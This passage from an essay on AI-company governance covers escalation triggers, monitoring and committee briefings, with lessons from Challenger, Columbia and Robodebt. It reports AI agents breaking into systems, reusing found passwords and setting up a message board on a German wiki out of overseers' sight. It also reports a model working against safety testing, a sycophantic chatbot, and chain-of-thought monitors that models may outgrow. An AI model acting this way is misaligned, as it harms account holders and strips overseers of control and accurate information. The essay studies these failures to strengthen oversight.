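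OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must join the response to an incident, and who has the right to pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The right to approve a restart may be the most useful, because someone who has to sign off on it has a reason to ask what else is known about the system. Nobody seems to have asked the right people that question before 7 July.

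The most concrete remedy is a time limit on checking alerts. Monitoring software reads the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and pages staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff now need a reason to let the activity continue, whereas on 27 June they seem to have needed a reason to stop it. The new rule makes sense because an unnecessary pause does less harm than a break-in.

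The rule will also cause unnecessary pauses. The invented monitor raises 1,000 false alarms a month. If staff failed to clear one in ten of them within half an hour, they would pause tests about 100 times a month. OpenAI limits the number of pauses by applying the rule only to the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary. Someone still has to judge which alerts are the most severe, and the alert of 19 July, for "unusual" activity on internal accounts, might not have been one of them.

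When OpenAI published the plan, the company was still developing the severity triggers and the software that would end a test if nobody answered a page. The published plan sets no severity level at which the Safety Advisory Group or the board must be told of an incident. It should help engineers stop a dangerous test, but it could leave committee members as uninformed as before.

OpenAI's main evidence that the remedies work is a reconstruction. It argues that its present monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. It also shows only that staff would have received an alert, and the test continued after they received one on 27 June.

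The monitors also depend on the model's reasoning staying informative. OpenAI researchers have warned that the company's model Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, according to Fortune (2026).

Later events are weak evidence of whether the remedies work. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that in September two outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had turned a German wiki into another message board. The agents had done this in May, before the remedies existed. Later in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, Mills reports, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". The pause shows that OpenAI's leaders will stop work over a hazard the press has reported, but not whether they would hear of one it hadn't. OpenAI does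 not appear to have published how many alerts its staff have received under the new rules, how many were false, or how often anyone paused a test.

### Challenger and the six waivers

In the 1980s, NASA had a formal escalation system with several levels of review before each launch, but a known hazard still failed to reach the top level. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber seals, called O-rings, failed in the cold.

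The presidential Rogers Commission reported in 1986 that the decision to launch Challenger was flawed. The people who made it did not know about the recent problems with the booster seals. They also did not know that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had opposed launching in such cold weather and still did after their managers overruled them.

Four levels of management lay between the engineers and the final decision. From lowest to highest, they were Morton Thiokol, the booster project office at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, the shuttle programme manager at the Johnson Space Center in Texas, and the head of space flight at headquarters in Washington.

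In the summer of 1985 an inspection showed that one seal in a joint had failed on an earlier flight and that its backup had started to erode. The booster project manager at Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem was serious enough to justify not launching. This worked much like an escalation trigger, but the same manager could also waive the constraint, and did so for six flights in a row. The commission found that neither the programme manager nor the head of space flight knew about the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness to fly.

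A waiver can be proper. The project manager had engineering analyses concluding that the backup seal would hold, and the six flights returned safely. But each waiver made a reason not to fly look settled, and no NASA rule required every level to consider it. Five days before the launch, Marshall's problem-tracking system recorded the seal problem as closed, although nobody had fixed the joint. The commission recommended a policy on who may impose and remove launch constraints.

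The evening before the launch, Morton Thiokol's engineers and managers argued with Marshall's managers by telephone about the cold. The project manager did not tell the two levels above him, and later testified that the question belonged at the project's own level. The launch broke no rule and so needed no waiver, because NASA had a minimum air temperature for launch but none for the seals. No rule therefore sent the engineers' objection higher, and the people who heard it decided how far it went.

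### How structure can hide a hazard

The Rogers Commission was troubled by what it saw as a tendency among Marshall's managers to contain serious problems and solve them internally. The sociologist Diane Vaughan took a less accusing view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In Vaughan's account, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules, including the rules on waivers, and did not set out to conceal anything. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to describe how the way an organisation divides its work and passes information up can prevent people from understanding a danger that nobody is hiding.

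In the readiness reviews, engineers began with detailed charts, and the presentation became shorter at each level because senior managers had a whole shuttle to consider. The reviews also concentrated on what had changed since the last flight. Damage to the seals counted as a change the first time. Once engineers had analysed it and judged it acceptable, similar damage on a later flight fell within past experience and no longer counted. Senior managers could therefore receive an accurate list of new problems that left out an older problem that was getting worse.

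Vaughan also describes a "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept something they once regarded as a warning. After each safe return, damaged seals seemed more ordinary. The same could happen at an AI company if its agents broke out of bounds in test after test without hurting anyone. The thousandth incident would seem less alarming than the first, even if the agents had become much better at breaking out.

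The House of Representatives' science committee, which held its own inquiry in 1986, disagreed with the Rogers Commission about how much communication mattered. It concluded that information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management, and that the real failure was years of poor technical decisions. This objection is serious because officials at headquarters had attended a briefing on seal damage in August 1985, and the Rogers Commission itself thought the briefing detailed enough to require action before the next flight.

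The two inquiries are easier to reconcile in light of what headquarters had heard. It had received word that the seals were eroding, with a recommendation that the shuttle could keep flying, but had not heard about the six waivers or the engineers' objection the night before. Better escalation would have informed headquarters of the waivers and the objection. That might not have been enough, since managers who had accepted the hazard in August could have accepted it again in January.

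At Marshall, a few managers knew most of the history and decided that it need not go higher. At OpenAI, by contrast, different groups seem to have known different parts of the history, and perhaps nobody ever decided to keep those parts from the leaders of the response. A rule that waivers must go up a level would have helped at NASA, but not with the message board, because nobody had imposed a constraint to waive. OpenAI needed someone to look up earlier alerts about the same system before the tests restarted.

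New procedures can also lose their effect over time. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident, despite the reforms that followed it.

### Triggers for the invented agent

For the company whose agent uses passwords it finds, a short set of triggers might look like this.

| What happens | Who must hear, and how soon | Who may grant an exception |
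|---|---|---|
| The agent enters a real system without permission | On-call engineer at once, who pauses the agent unless the alert proves false within 30 minutes; committee chair the same day | Nobody |
| The agent crosses a boundary in a new way, even harmlessly | Head of safety within a day; committee at its next meeting | Committee chair |
| More than 500 events a month get past the safeguards, or the agent deletes something a customer cannot restore | Head of product within a day; committee within a week | Committee |
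| A second alert concerns the same system within 60 days | Head of security, who reads the earlier alerts before anyone restarts the system | Chief executive |
| Anyone grants an exception | Committee at its next meeting, with the number granted so far | Nobody |

The second row covers signals like the one in late May, and the fourth would have connected the alert of 27 June with the one of 5 July. The last row addresses the problem at Marshall. A committee that reads "sixth exception for this hazard" learns that exceptions are accumulating, which it could not learn from six separate decisions that each looked reasonable.

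Any employee should be able to escalate a finding that meets none of these triggers, because the next serious hazard may not be on the list. Staff who decide against escalating a borderline finding should write one line in the register with their name and reason, so that an auditor can later see whether several people have independently dismissed the same hazard.

The committee should set the thresholds for what gets reported to it, because it will go uninformed if they are too high. It will sometimes set them too low. If 60 findings arrive every month, members will skim them, and the head of product may reasonably ask to raise the limit from 500 events a month to 1,000. The committee may well agree, but the head of product shouldn't be able to make that change alone, because it doubles the number of intrusions into customers' accounts that can happen before the committee hears of them.

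## Turning technical findings into a paper every member can read

A technical finding usually reaches the governance committee as a few lines in a paper that covers many other topics. Whoever condensed the long technical report into those lines may have left out the part the committee needed.

### Why the committee needs a summary

On 9 June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. At two minutes a page, a committee member would need more than ten hours to read it. The reviewer, who regularly reads these documents, admits to skipping parts. Twelve weeks after the June release, Anthropic released the next version with a card of more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and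 Mythos 5.1*.

Most committee members will read the two-page executive summary at the front, or a colleague's summary of it. They would miss a result in the June card from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test it. The executive summary leaves this out and calls the model's behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. It does mention that the model had become worse at handling conversations about suicide.

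Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared the card with others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Anthropic reported several such setbacks quietly, under a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documents have similar problems. Anthropic may have had a reason to leave the sevenfold increase out of two pages, since a sevenfold increase could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Simula's article doesn't give the starting rate either. The researchers studied the documents rather than their readers, so they can't tell how many people missed the result.

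A longer card would not solve the problem. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### What a summary loses

Suppose three people at the company with the password-using agent describe the same finding, each working from the previous description.

| Document | Text (invented) |
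|---|---|
| Tester's report | In 40 of 20,000 runs in mock accounts, the February version used passwords it had found to enter other people's accounts. In 3 runs it deleted records. Only 2 of the 200 tasks involved shared folders. I would not release this yet. |
| Safety team's summary | The agent exceeded its permissions in 0.2% of tests. A login filter blocks 90% of cases. |
| Committee paper | Agent permissions: low residual risk. Safeguards in place. |

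The summaries left out facts the committee needs, though nobody lied. The safety team dropped the test conditions, so the committee can't ask whether customers use shared folders more than the testers did. It also dropped the tester's objection, perhaps because an opinion seemed out of place in a summary of results. The 90% looks reliable because the summary omits that it comes from 40 runs. The last version also drops any link to harm, so a general counsel who reads "agent permissions" has no reason to think of a customer whose records have disappeared.

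Test conditions can greatly change a result. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, points out that the model used OpenAI's own connecting software, which let it reuse earlier reasoning. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software.

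Both scores are correct, and which one matters to a committee depends on how the company will run the model. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) note in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often report the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings. A difference between two suppliers' headline scores may therefore come from their test software rather than their models.

### The Columbia slide

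On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing, making a hole in the wing's heat protection. When the shuttle returned to Earth 16 days later, hot gas entered the wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing its crew of seven.

While the shuttle Columbia was in flight, engineers tried to work out how bad the damage was. They knew that foam had hit the wing, but none of the ground cameras had a clear view of the impact, according to the investigators' account in Spaceflight Now. The engineers also had data from tests in which foam hit the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. But the piece that hit Columbia was more than 600 times as large as the test pieces, so the data could not show that the wing was safe.

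The engineers put this on a slide for managers. Its title, in the largest type, was about the "conservatism" of the test data, meaning that the calculations probably overstated the damage. The comparison of sizes was at the bottom, abbreviated and in small type. A manager reading from the top would have learned that the engineers had checked the tests and found them reassuring. The managers decided that the foam strike did not endanger the flight.

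The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in its 2003 report that a senior manager could easily read the slide and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation" (quoted in *NYT Magazine*, 2003). The board drew on an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data. According to Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence*, Tufte believes the presentation hid how little the engineers knew and reassured officials that the crew needed no rescue.

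Not everyone agrees with Tufte, as the magazine notes, and the slide was not the main cause of the accident. The investigators gave NASA's history and organisation as much weight as the physical damage, according to Spaceflight Now's summary of their report. Foam had hit shuttles many times, and NASA had come to tolerate it without enough engineering justification. Safety staff who should have challenged this stayed silent. Managers who were used to foam strikes might have dismissed a clear slide too. The engineers also chose the reassuring title, so some of them may have believed it. The case against the slide rests on how it reads, because nobody tested how managers responded to different versions.

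A better slide would still have taken almost no effort. It could have been one sentence: "This foam was 600 times larger than any we have tested, so we do not know whether the wing will survive." The engineers had also asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, which managers never obtained, and such a slide would have made that request harder to turn down.

### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

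Writers often express probabilities in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives each of its probability phrases an official range. "Very unlikely", for example, means a probability below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these phrases as the panel intends. They asked 223 volunteers at a US university to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. Another could also open the panel's table of definitions. A third saw the panel's numerical range next to each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

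| Phrase | Official meaning | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, words and figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. Readers also differed widely, and a quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%. Adding numbers reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The improvement was modest, since the typical reader still put "very unlikely" at 17% even when the same sentence included "10% or less".

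Some of the confusion may come from how the sentences were worded. The researchers reworded four of them to get enough uses of "unlikely", and three of those ended up with double negatives, such as it being very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But readers' estimates did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same phrase.

The pattern also holds beyond one American campus. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and adding numbers helped.

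Figures that define a phrase such as "low risk" do little good unless they appear next to it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports. One group saw the official range in brackets after each phrase, a second could make it pop up with the mouse, a third could open a table, and a fourth had no figures. The researchers measured how far each reader's own range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two share 10 of the 19 points they span, an overlap of 53%. Average overlap was 66% with brackets and 32% without figures, and the table and pop-up made little difference. In an earlier study by Budescu's team, readers opened a linked table only one time in eight, so a definition of "low risk" in an appendix will probably reach few committee members.

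These volunteers read isolated sentences with nothing at stake and, unlike committee members, couldn't ask the author what a word meant. But members who think they already understand "unlikely" have no reason to ask.

Many specialists prefer words because a figure can suggest more precision than they have. Two Indian IPCC authors disagreed about adding figures, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. Giving a range avoids much of the false precision, since "between 1% and 10%" is openly vague. Readers in the 2009 experiment did notice how wide a range was, and those who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ones themselves.

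### The trouble with "low risk"

"Low risk" is harder to interpret than "very unlikely" because it combines likelihood with severity, and readers can't tell how much each contributed. None of these experiments tested "low risk", but readers probably disagree about it too, given how much they disagree about "very unlikely".

Borrowing an official vocabulary for probabilities would not help much. "Very unlikely" means below 10% to the climate panel but 5–20% to US intelligence agencies. The panel's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. The invented agent misuses passwords in 0.2% of tasks without its filter and 0.02% with it, so both rates would get the same label, as would one in a billion. Phrases suited to forecasting single events are almost useless for describing something a model does a million times a month.

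Anthropic's 2026 cards show how such labels can mislead. The body of the June card rated alignment risk, the risk that the model acts against people's intentions, as "very low". The executive summary said "low" until Anthropic corrected it 16 days later. The error was harmless because it slightly overstated the company's own estimate of the risk, but nobody who read only the summary could have spotted it, since the summary didn't define either label or attach a figure to it.

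Three weeks after the June card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, rated its alignment risk "very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". A committee that saw only "very low" would not have learned that the risk had gone up.

If specialists can give a rate for a hazard, the paper should include it beside a word like "low". For catastrophic risks, they often can't. The paper should then state that "low" is a judgement, name who made it, and describe what has changed since the previous judgement.

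### When the figures look good and the testers are uneasy

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release. Automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers, who spend hours talking to each model before launch, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while but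 had no test for it in its launch process. The company knew about the testers' doubts but released the update anyway, mainly because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor check for sycophancy. People tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them, so a sycophantic model can do well in a trial that measures what users like. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably made it more agreeable.

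The people who decided on the release therefore heard a dissenting view, but it was only a vague feeling set against test scores. Whoever writes the briefing can reduce this imbalance by asking the uneasy tester for two or three example conversations with the model and a sentence about who might be hurt. A committee can discuss a specific example such as "I said I was about to quit my job in a rage, and it cheered me on."

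Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give the automated tests and the trial more weight than the testers' judgment. That is easier to see with hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out fine. If they felt it about every other update, always deferring to them would block half of all releases. A company could measure how often testers' doubts are justified by having them write the doubts down before each launch and checking a month later which ones came true.

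OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking the launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when trial results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and publish known limitations with smaller updates.

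Outsiders can't easily check the main promise, because if OpenAI blocked a launch on a tester's word, the public would probably never find out. The company has since become more explicit about what good test results can't show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. But OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations six days after publishing the card, so a committee paper from the first week could have missed the additions. A briefing should give the date of any system card it relies on.

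### A briefing in about 150 words

This is how the invented company might present the agent's use of passwords to its committee.

| Heading | Text (invented) |
|---|---|
| What could happen | The agent finds a colleague's password in a shared folder, opens that person's account, and reads private files or deletes records. |
| How often | About 200 times in a million tasks, which is one month's use, with the login filter on. Between 15 and 150 of these could be deletions. |
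| How sure we are | Not very. Chance alone could put the monthly figure anywhere from 40 to 640. If customers use shared folders five times as much as our tests did, expect about 1,000. |
| What would change our mind | We recommend release with deletion switched off. If a two-week trial with volunteer customers points to more than 500 events a month, we would wait. |
| Who disagrees | The lead tester would wait for the locked password store, due in May, because our tests included few shared folders. |
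| What you must decide | Release in full, release with deletion switched off, or wait until May. |

The first row describes an event and the people it would harm, without naming the test. Budescu and colleagues advise writers to define an event precisely before giving its probability, because readers may disagree about the event as much as about the probability. If the row said only "permission violation", one member might picture the agent opening the wrong folder, and another might picture it logging in as the finance director.

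The paper gives the frequency as a count because 0.02% of tasks looks negligible, while 200 intrusions a month is roughly what the complaints department would have to deal with. It also gives the number of tasks, so that members can work out what happens if use doubles. It lists deletions separately because they do more damage than reading a file.

The row on certainty separates chance from the choice of test tasks because the two need different remedies. Another 20,000 runs of the same tasks would narrow the first range but provide no information about customers with more shared folders. Budescu and colleagues likewise recommend that writers state where uncertainty comes from and whether more research could reduce it. A blunt "not very" may lead some members to discount the figures altogether, but that is less dangerous than letting them treat 200 as a measurement of real use.

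Before the trial starts, the team states which result would change its recommendation, so it can't quietly move the limit afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found this missing from Anthropic's November system card. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that its new model did not cross the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but wanted to know what kind of higher score would have crossed it. The limit of 500 in the briefing is the ceiling the invented company had already set in its risk register.

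The dissent row gives the name of the person who disagrees, their reason and the alternative they propose. With only "Some staff have concerns", the committee would have no argument to weigh and nobody to question. If nobody disagrees, the row should list who was asked, because agreement among three people who built the agent is weaker evidence than agreement among ten who tried to break it.

The last row lists waiting as an ordinary choice. If the paper listed only approval, a member who preferred to wait would have to propose it alone, with a launch date already set.

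The briefing leaves out how the filter works, the statistical method and the wording of the test tasks. Members can find these in the register entry, except for any details the company restricts. The briefing covers only one hazard, and writing one for each of the register's 60 entries would produce about 9,000 words, which members would soon be skimming again. Hazards that could change the vote, including any on which a specialist disagrees with the recommendation, should get a full briefing, and the others can have a line each. The lead tester should read the final version before the paper goes out, because the person who ran the tests is the most likely to notice that an important condition is missing.

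## Who receives the information, and who can hold it back

The lead tester has read the briefing on the agent's use of passwords and found it accurate, but it still has to reach the seven members of the committee. A secretary decides who gets the briefing, an executive may shorten it again, and the chair decides whether the meeting will discuss it. Any of them can keep the people who vote from learning about a hazard, usually by accident but occasionally on purpose.

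### Lists, edits and agendas

Distribution lists go wrong for ordinary reasons. A member who changed jobs still receives the papers, and the successor doesn't. A deputy who was never on the list votes in a member's place. A security rule strips attachments from e-mails to outside directors, who read the cover note and assume nothing else was sent.

Whoever edits the briefing last can remove information that others took care to include. For example, the head of product might drop the tester's objection to fit a page limit, so the secretary should refuse any change the tester hasn't seen.

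The chair usually sets the agenda, often after talking to the chief executive. An item marked "for noting" gets no debate, and one placed late in a long meeting gets little. If the chief executive also chairs the committee, the person most eager to launch a model can decide whether the committee discusses its hazards. A standing rule letting the head of safety, or any two members, put a hazard on the agenda would prevent this.

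If each of seven members attends nine meetings in ten, all seven will be present at only 48% of meetings. Anyone absent misses what the specialist says aloud, and the minutes may record only that the committee "noted the risk and approved release". If two of the seven seats also change hands each year, three of the people who heard about a hazard will have left within 18 months. New members should get every open hazard and every exception still in force before their first vote, and absent members should get a call within a few days. The register has a field for who has been told, which can be used to check whether this happened.

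### Why a single route is fragile

Suppose a tester tells the safety lead, who tells the head of product, who tells the chief executive, who tells the committee. If each of the four passes on 90% of the hazards they know about, the committee hears of only about 66% (0.9⁴). For 95% to reach it, each person would have to pass on almost 99%.

If a second route of the same length is independent of the first, it raises the probability that information about the hazard arrives from 0.66 to 0.88. Each route fails with probability 0.34, so both fail with probability 0.34 × 0.34, or about 0.12. A second route with only two hand-overs would raise the probability of arrival to 0.93.

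Real routes are seldom independent, because they tend to share people. If both routes start from the same tester's write-up and end with the same secretary, the 0.88 falls to 0.78. Routes also fail for shared reasons. A launch date puts pressure on everyone, and two managers who learned about the model from the same misleading summary will both think the hazard is minor. If one executive wants to hold a finding back and both routes run through people who report to that executive, the second route adds almost nothing.

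People may also take less care to pass on a hazard when they know of another route to the committee, since each can assume that someone else has reported it. If each route had four hand-overs, and the chance of passing the hazard on at each one fell from 0.9 to 0.8, two independent routes would inform the committee with probability 0.65, about the same as one careful route (0.66).

### What OpenAI's directors were told

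OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director of the company, learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) courtroom report of her May 2026 testimony. She was not surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed". She was testifying in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying its nonprofit mission. Toner described the launch as one of several major developments that directors did not hear about, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Another former director, Tasha McCauley, also testified that Altman had not told the board of the decision to launch, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

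In a second case, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had set up a joint safety board of staff who were supposed to review new models before release. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes how Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India in late 2022 without that board's approval. OpenAI's directors learned of the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. In 2024, Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that the test had used GPT-4, but then confirmed that some users had received results from an early version and that the joint safety board had not reviewed it beforehand.

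Hagey also reports that Altman told directors the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork, which showed approval for only one. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports similar testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

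Altman rejected Toner's account when Toner first gave it publicly in 2024. He said that the company had talked to the board about its release plans, that ChatGPT was a "low-key research preview" nobody expected to become famous, and that the model behind it had been available for months. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 and found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming.

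During cross-examination, Musk's lawyers cited Toner's and Murati's testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). But the case was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle what directors knew.

The witnesses have their own interests. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman, and Murati now runs a competing company. The Microsoft test is the best supported of the three episodes, because Microsoft confirmed the central fact against its own interest. The ChatGPT launch is more debatable. An executive could have believed in good faith that adding a chat window to an existing model was too minor to bring to the board, but directors who knew of the plan could have asked what would happen if millions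 of people used it.

Directors learned of the missing approvals from a document and of the Indian test from a chance meeting. The usual route, through the chief executive, did not give them the facts in either case. This is a particular problem for a board because one of its main jobs is to judge the chief executive's work, as governance expert David Schizer explained at the trial (reported in The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

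### How a legal warning disappeared from Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to demand repayments from people who had received welfare benefits. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported, but the law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, averaging gave an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. The person therefore seemed to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

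The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and proposed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people whom an earlier Royal Commission had referred to it, traces the legal warning almost hour by hour.

| Date | What happened to the warning |
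|---|---|
| 18 December 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advise that averaged debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody tells Human Services before Christmas |
| 20 January 2015 | Social Services objects to Human Services in writing that the law does not support the method |
| 22 January | Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, deletes averaging and the need for new legislation from the description of the plan in a draft brief for ministers |
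| 23 January | Social Services asks for the legal point to go back in, in milder words after Human Services complains about its tone |
| 12–20 February | The brief reaches Scott Morrison, the minister for Social Services, with the need for legislation on page 10. Morrison approves further work |
| 27 February | Withnell tells Social Services that the revised plan will not use averaging, and has staff remove averaging from the proposal for cabinet and mark its checklist "no legislation required" |
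| 4–5 March | Lawyers at Social Services advise that the package will need some legislation. Officials ask Human Services to put this in the proposal, and it does not |
| 25 March | A cabinet committee approves the proposal |

The warning therefore dropped out of the cabinet proposal on 27 February, and attempts to restore it failed the following week. The commission found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services, which Withnell disputed, and classed this as corrupt conduct. It also found too little admissible evidence for a prosecution.

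Ordinary lapses helped hold the information back. One e-mail about the legal doubts sat with a budget team for three days before anyone forwarded it to the official drafting the proposal, and another seems never to have reached that official. The manager at Social Services who had objected most bluntly in January had returned to another post by March. The legal advice was a single cautious sentence. SBS reported that a former director at Social Services told the Royal Commission the advice was "black and white", but a reader who saw only "may not" could have taken it for a doubt that someone would sort out later.

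Both departments answered to ministers, so ministers could in principle have heard from either. But Human Services wrote the proposal, and Social Services' warning could reach the cabinet committee only if Human Services included it. Social Services could have gone to Morrison directly, but it didn't, because by 25 March two of its senior officials had changed their minds and decided that the law did not need changing, partly under pressure from Human Services. Social Services' most senior official signed off on the proposal.

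The two inquiries disagree about how much Morrison should have noticed. The Royal Commission thought that a minister who had read in February that the scheme needed legislation should have asked why the March proposal said it did not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered this unrealistic because the proposal was one of 51 from the same portfolio, and the cabinet committee worked mainly from the finance department's summaries and paid little attention to the attachments. Both positions are reasonable, but the disagreement would have been unnecessary if the March proposal had explained the change. If a hazard appeared in the last paper and is missing from the new one, the new paper should say who removed it and why.

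### Other ways to reach the board

One remedy is to let the head of safety speak to the board directly. Banks have a similar arrangement. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, advised in 2015 that a bank's chief risk officer should have direct access to the board, be able to meet it without executives present, and be removed only with the board's approval. The last condition matters because a head of safety may be reluctant to go to the board if the chief executive can dismiss them.

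If the head of safety has a direct line to the directors, he or she can still report only what he or she knows. In 2026, OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about the agents' message board, so a direct line from them to the directors would not have helped. Other specialists, such as the lead tester, should also be able to use the direct line.

Private sessions, in which directors meet specialists or each other without executives, work best as a fixed item at every meeting, because having to ask for one looks like an accusation. The sessions also let directors compare what each has heard. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman falsely told another director that McCauley wanted to remove Toner. Directors can quickly check a claim like that by talking privately. Specialists can be wrong too, and executives are not there to correct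 them, so the board should hear the executives' answer before it acts.

Attaching specialists' papers unedited would have dealt most directly with what happened in the Robodebt case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every version of a proposal officials send to other agencies or ministers include any legal advice on whether legislation is needed. It also wanted the checklist to show clearly who had given what advice. The prime minister's department told the National Anti-Corruption Commission in February 2026 that the government had adopted both rules.

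The cabinet committee barely looked at attachments, so its members might not have read the advice. But an official would find it much harder to write "no legislation required" on the front of a document with the opposite advice attached. The front page should give the attached paper's conclusion in its author's words, because most members will read no further.

People can get round this rule by leaving an awkward paper in draft indefinitely. The Royal Commission recommended that a department either have draft legal advice finalised within three months of receiving it or record why it has not. An AI company could apply the same requirement to test reports, with a shorter limit of perhaps two weeks.

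Finally, the secretary can keep a record of who received each version of a paper and when, and who changed it between versions. This takes very little work, though the record would not show that anyone read the paper. Such a record would probably have settled whether OpenAI's directors knew of the plan to launch ChatGPT, which Altman and Toner still remember differently.

### Reasons to limit access

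Some information about a model's hazards is itself dangerous. If testers find a prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen, anyone who obtains the prompt can use it until the developer fixes the model, and perhaps for longer on copies the developer doesn't control. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance per year of leaking the prompt, through carelessness or a stolen laptop. The yearly chance of a leak is then about 2% with two people and 13% with seven committee members and seven assistants. Most of those people would gain nothing from seeing the exact prompt.

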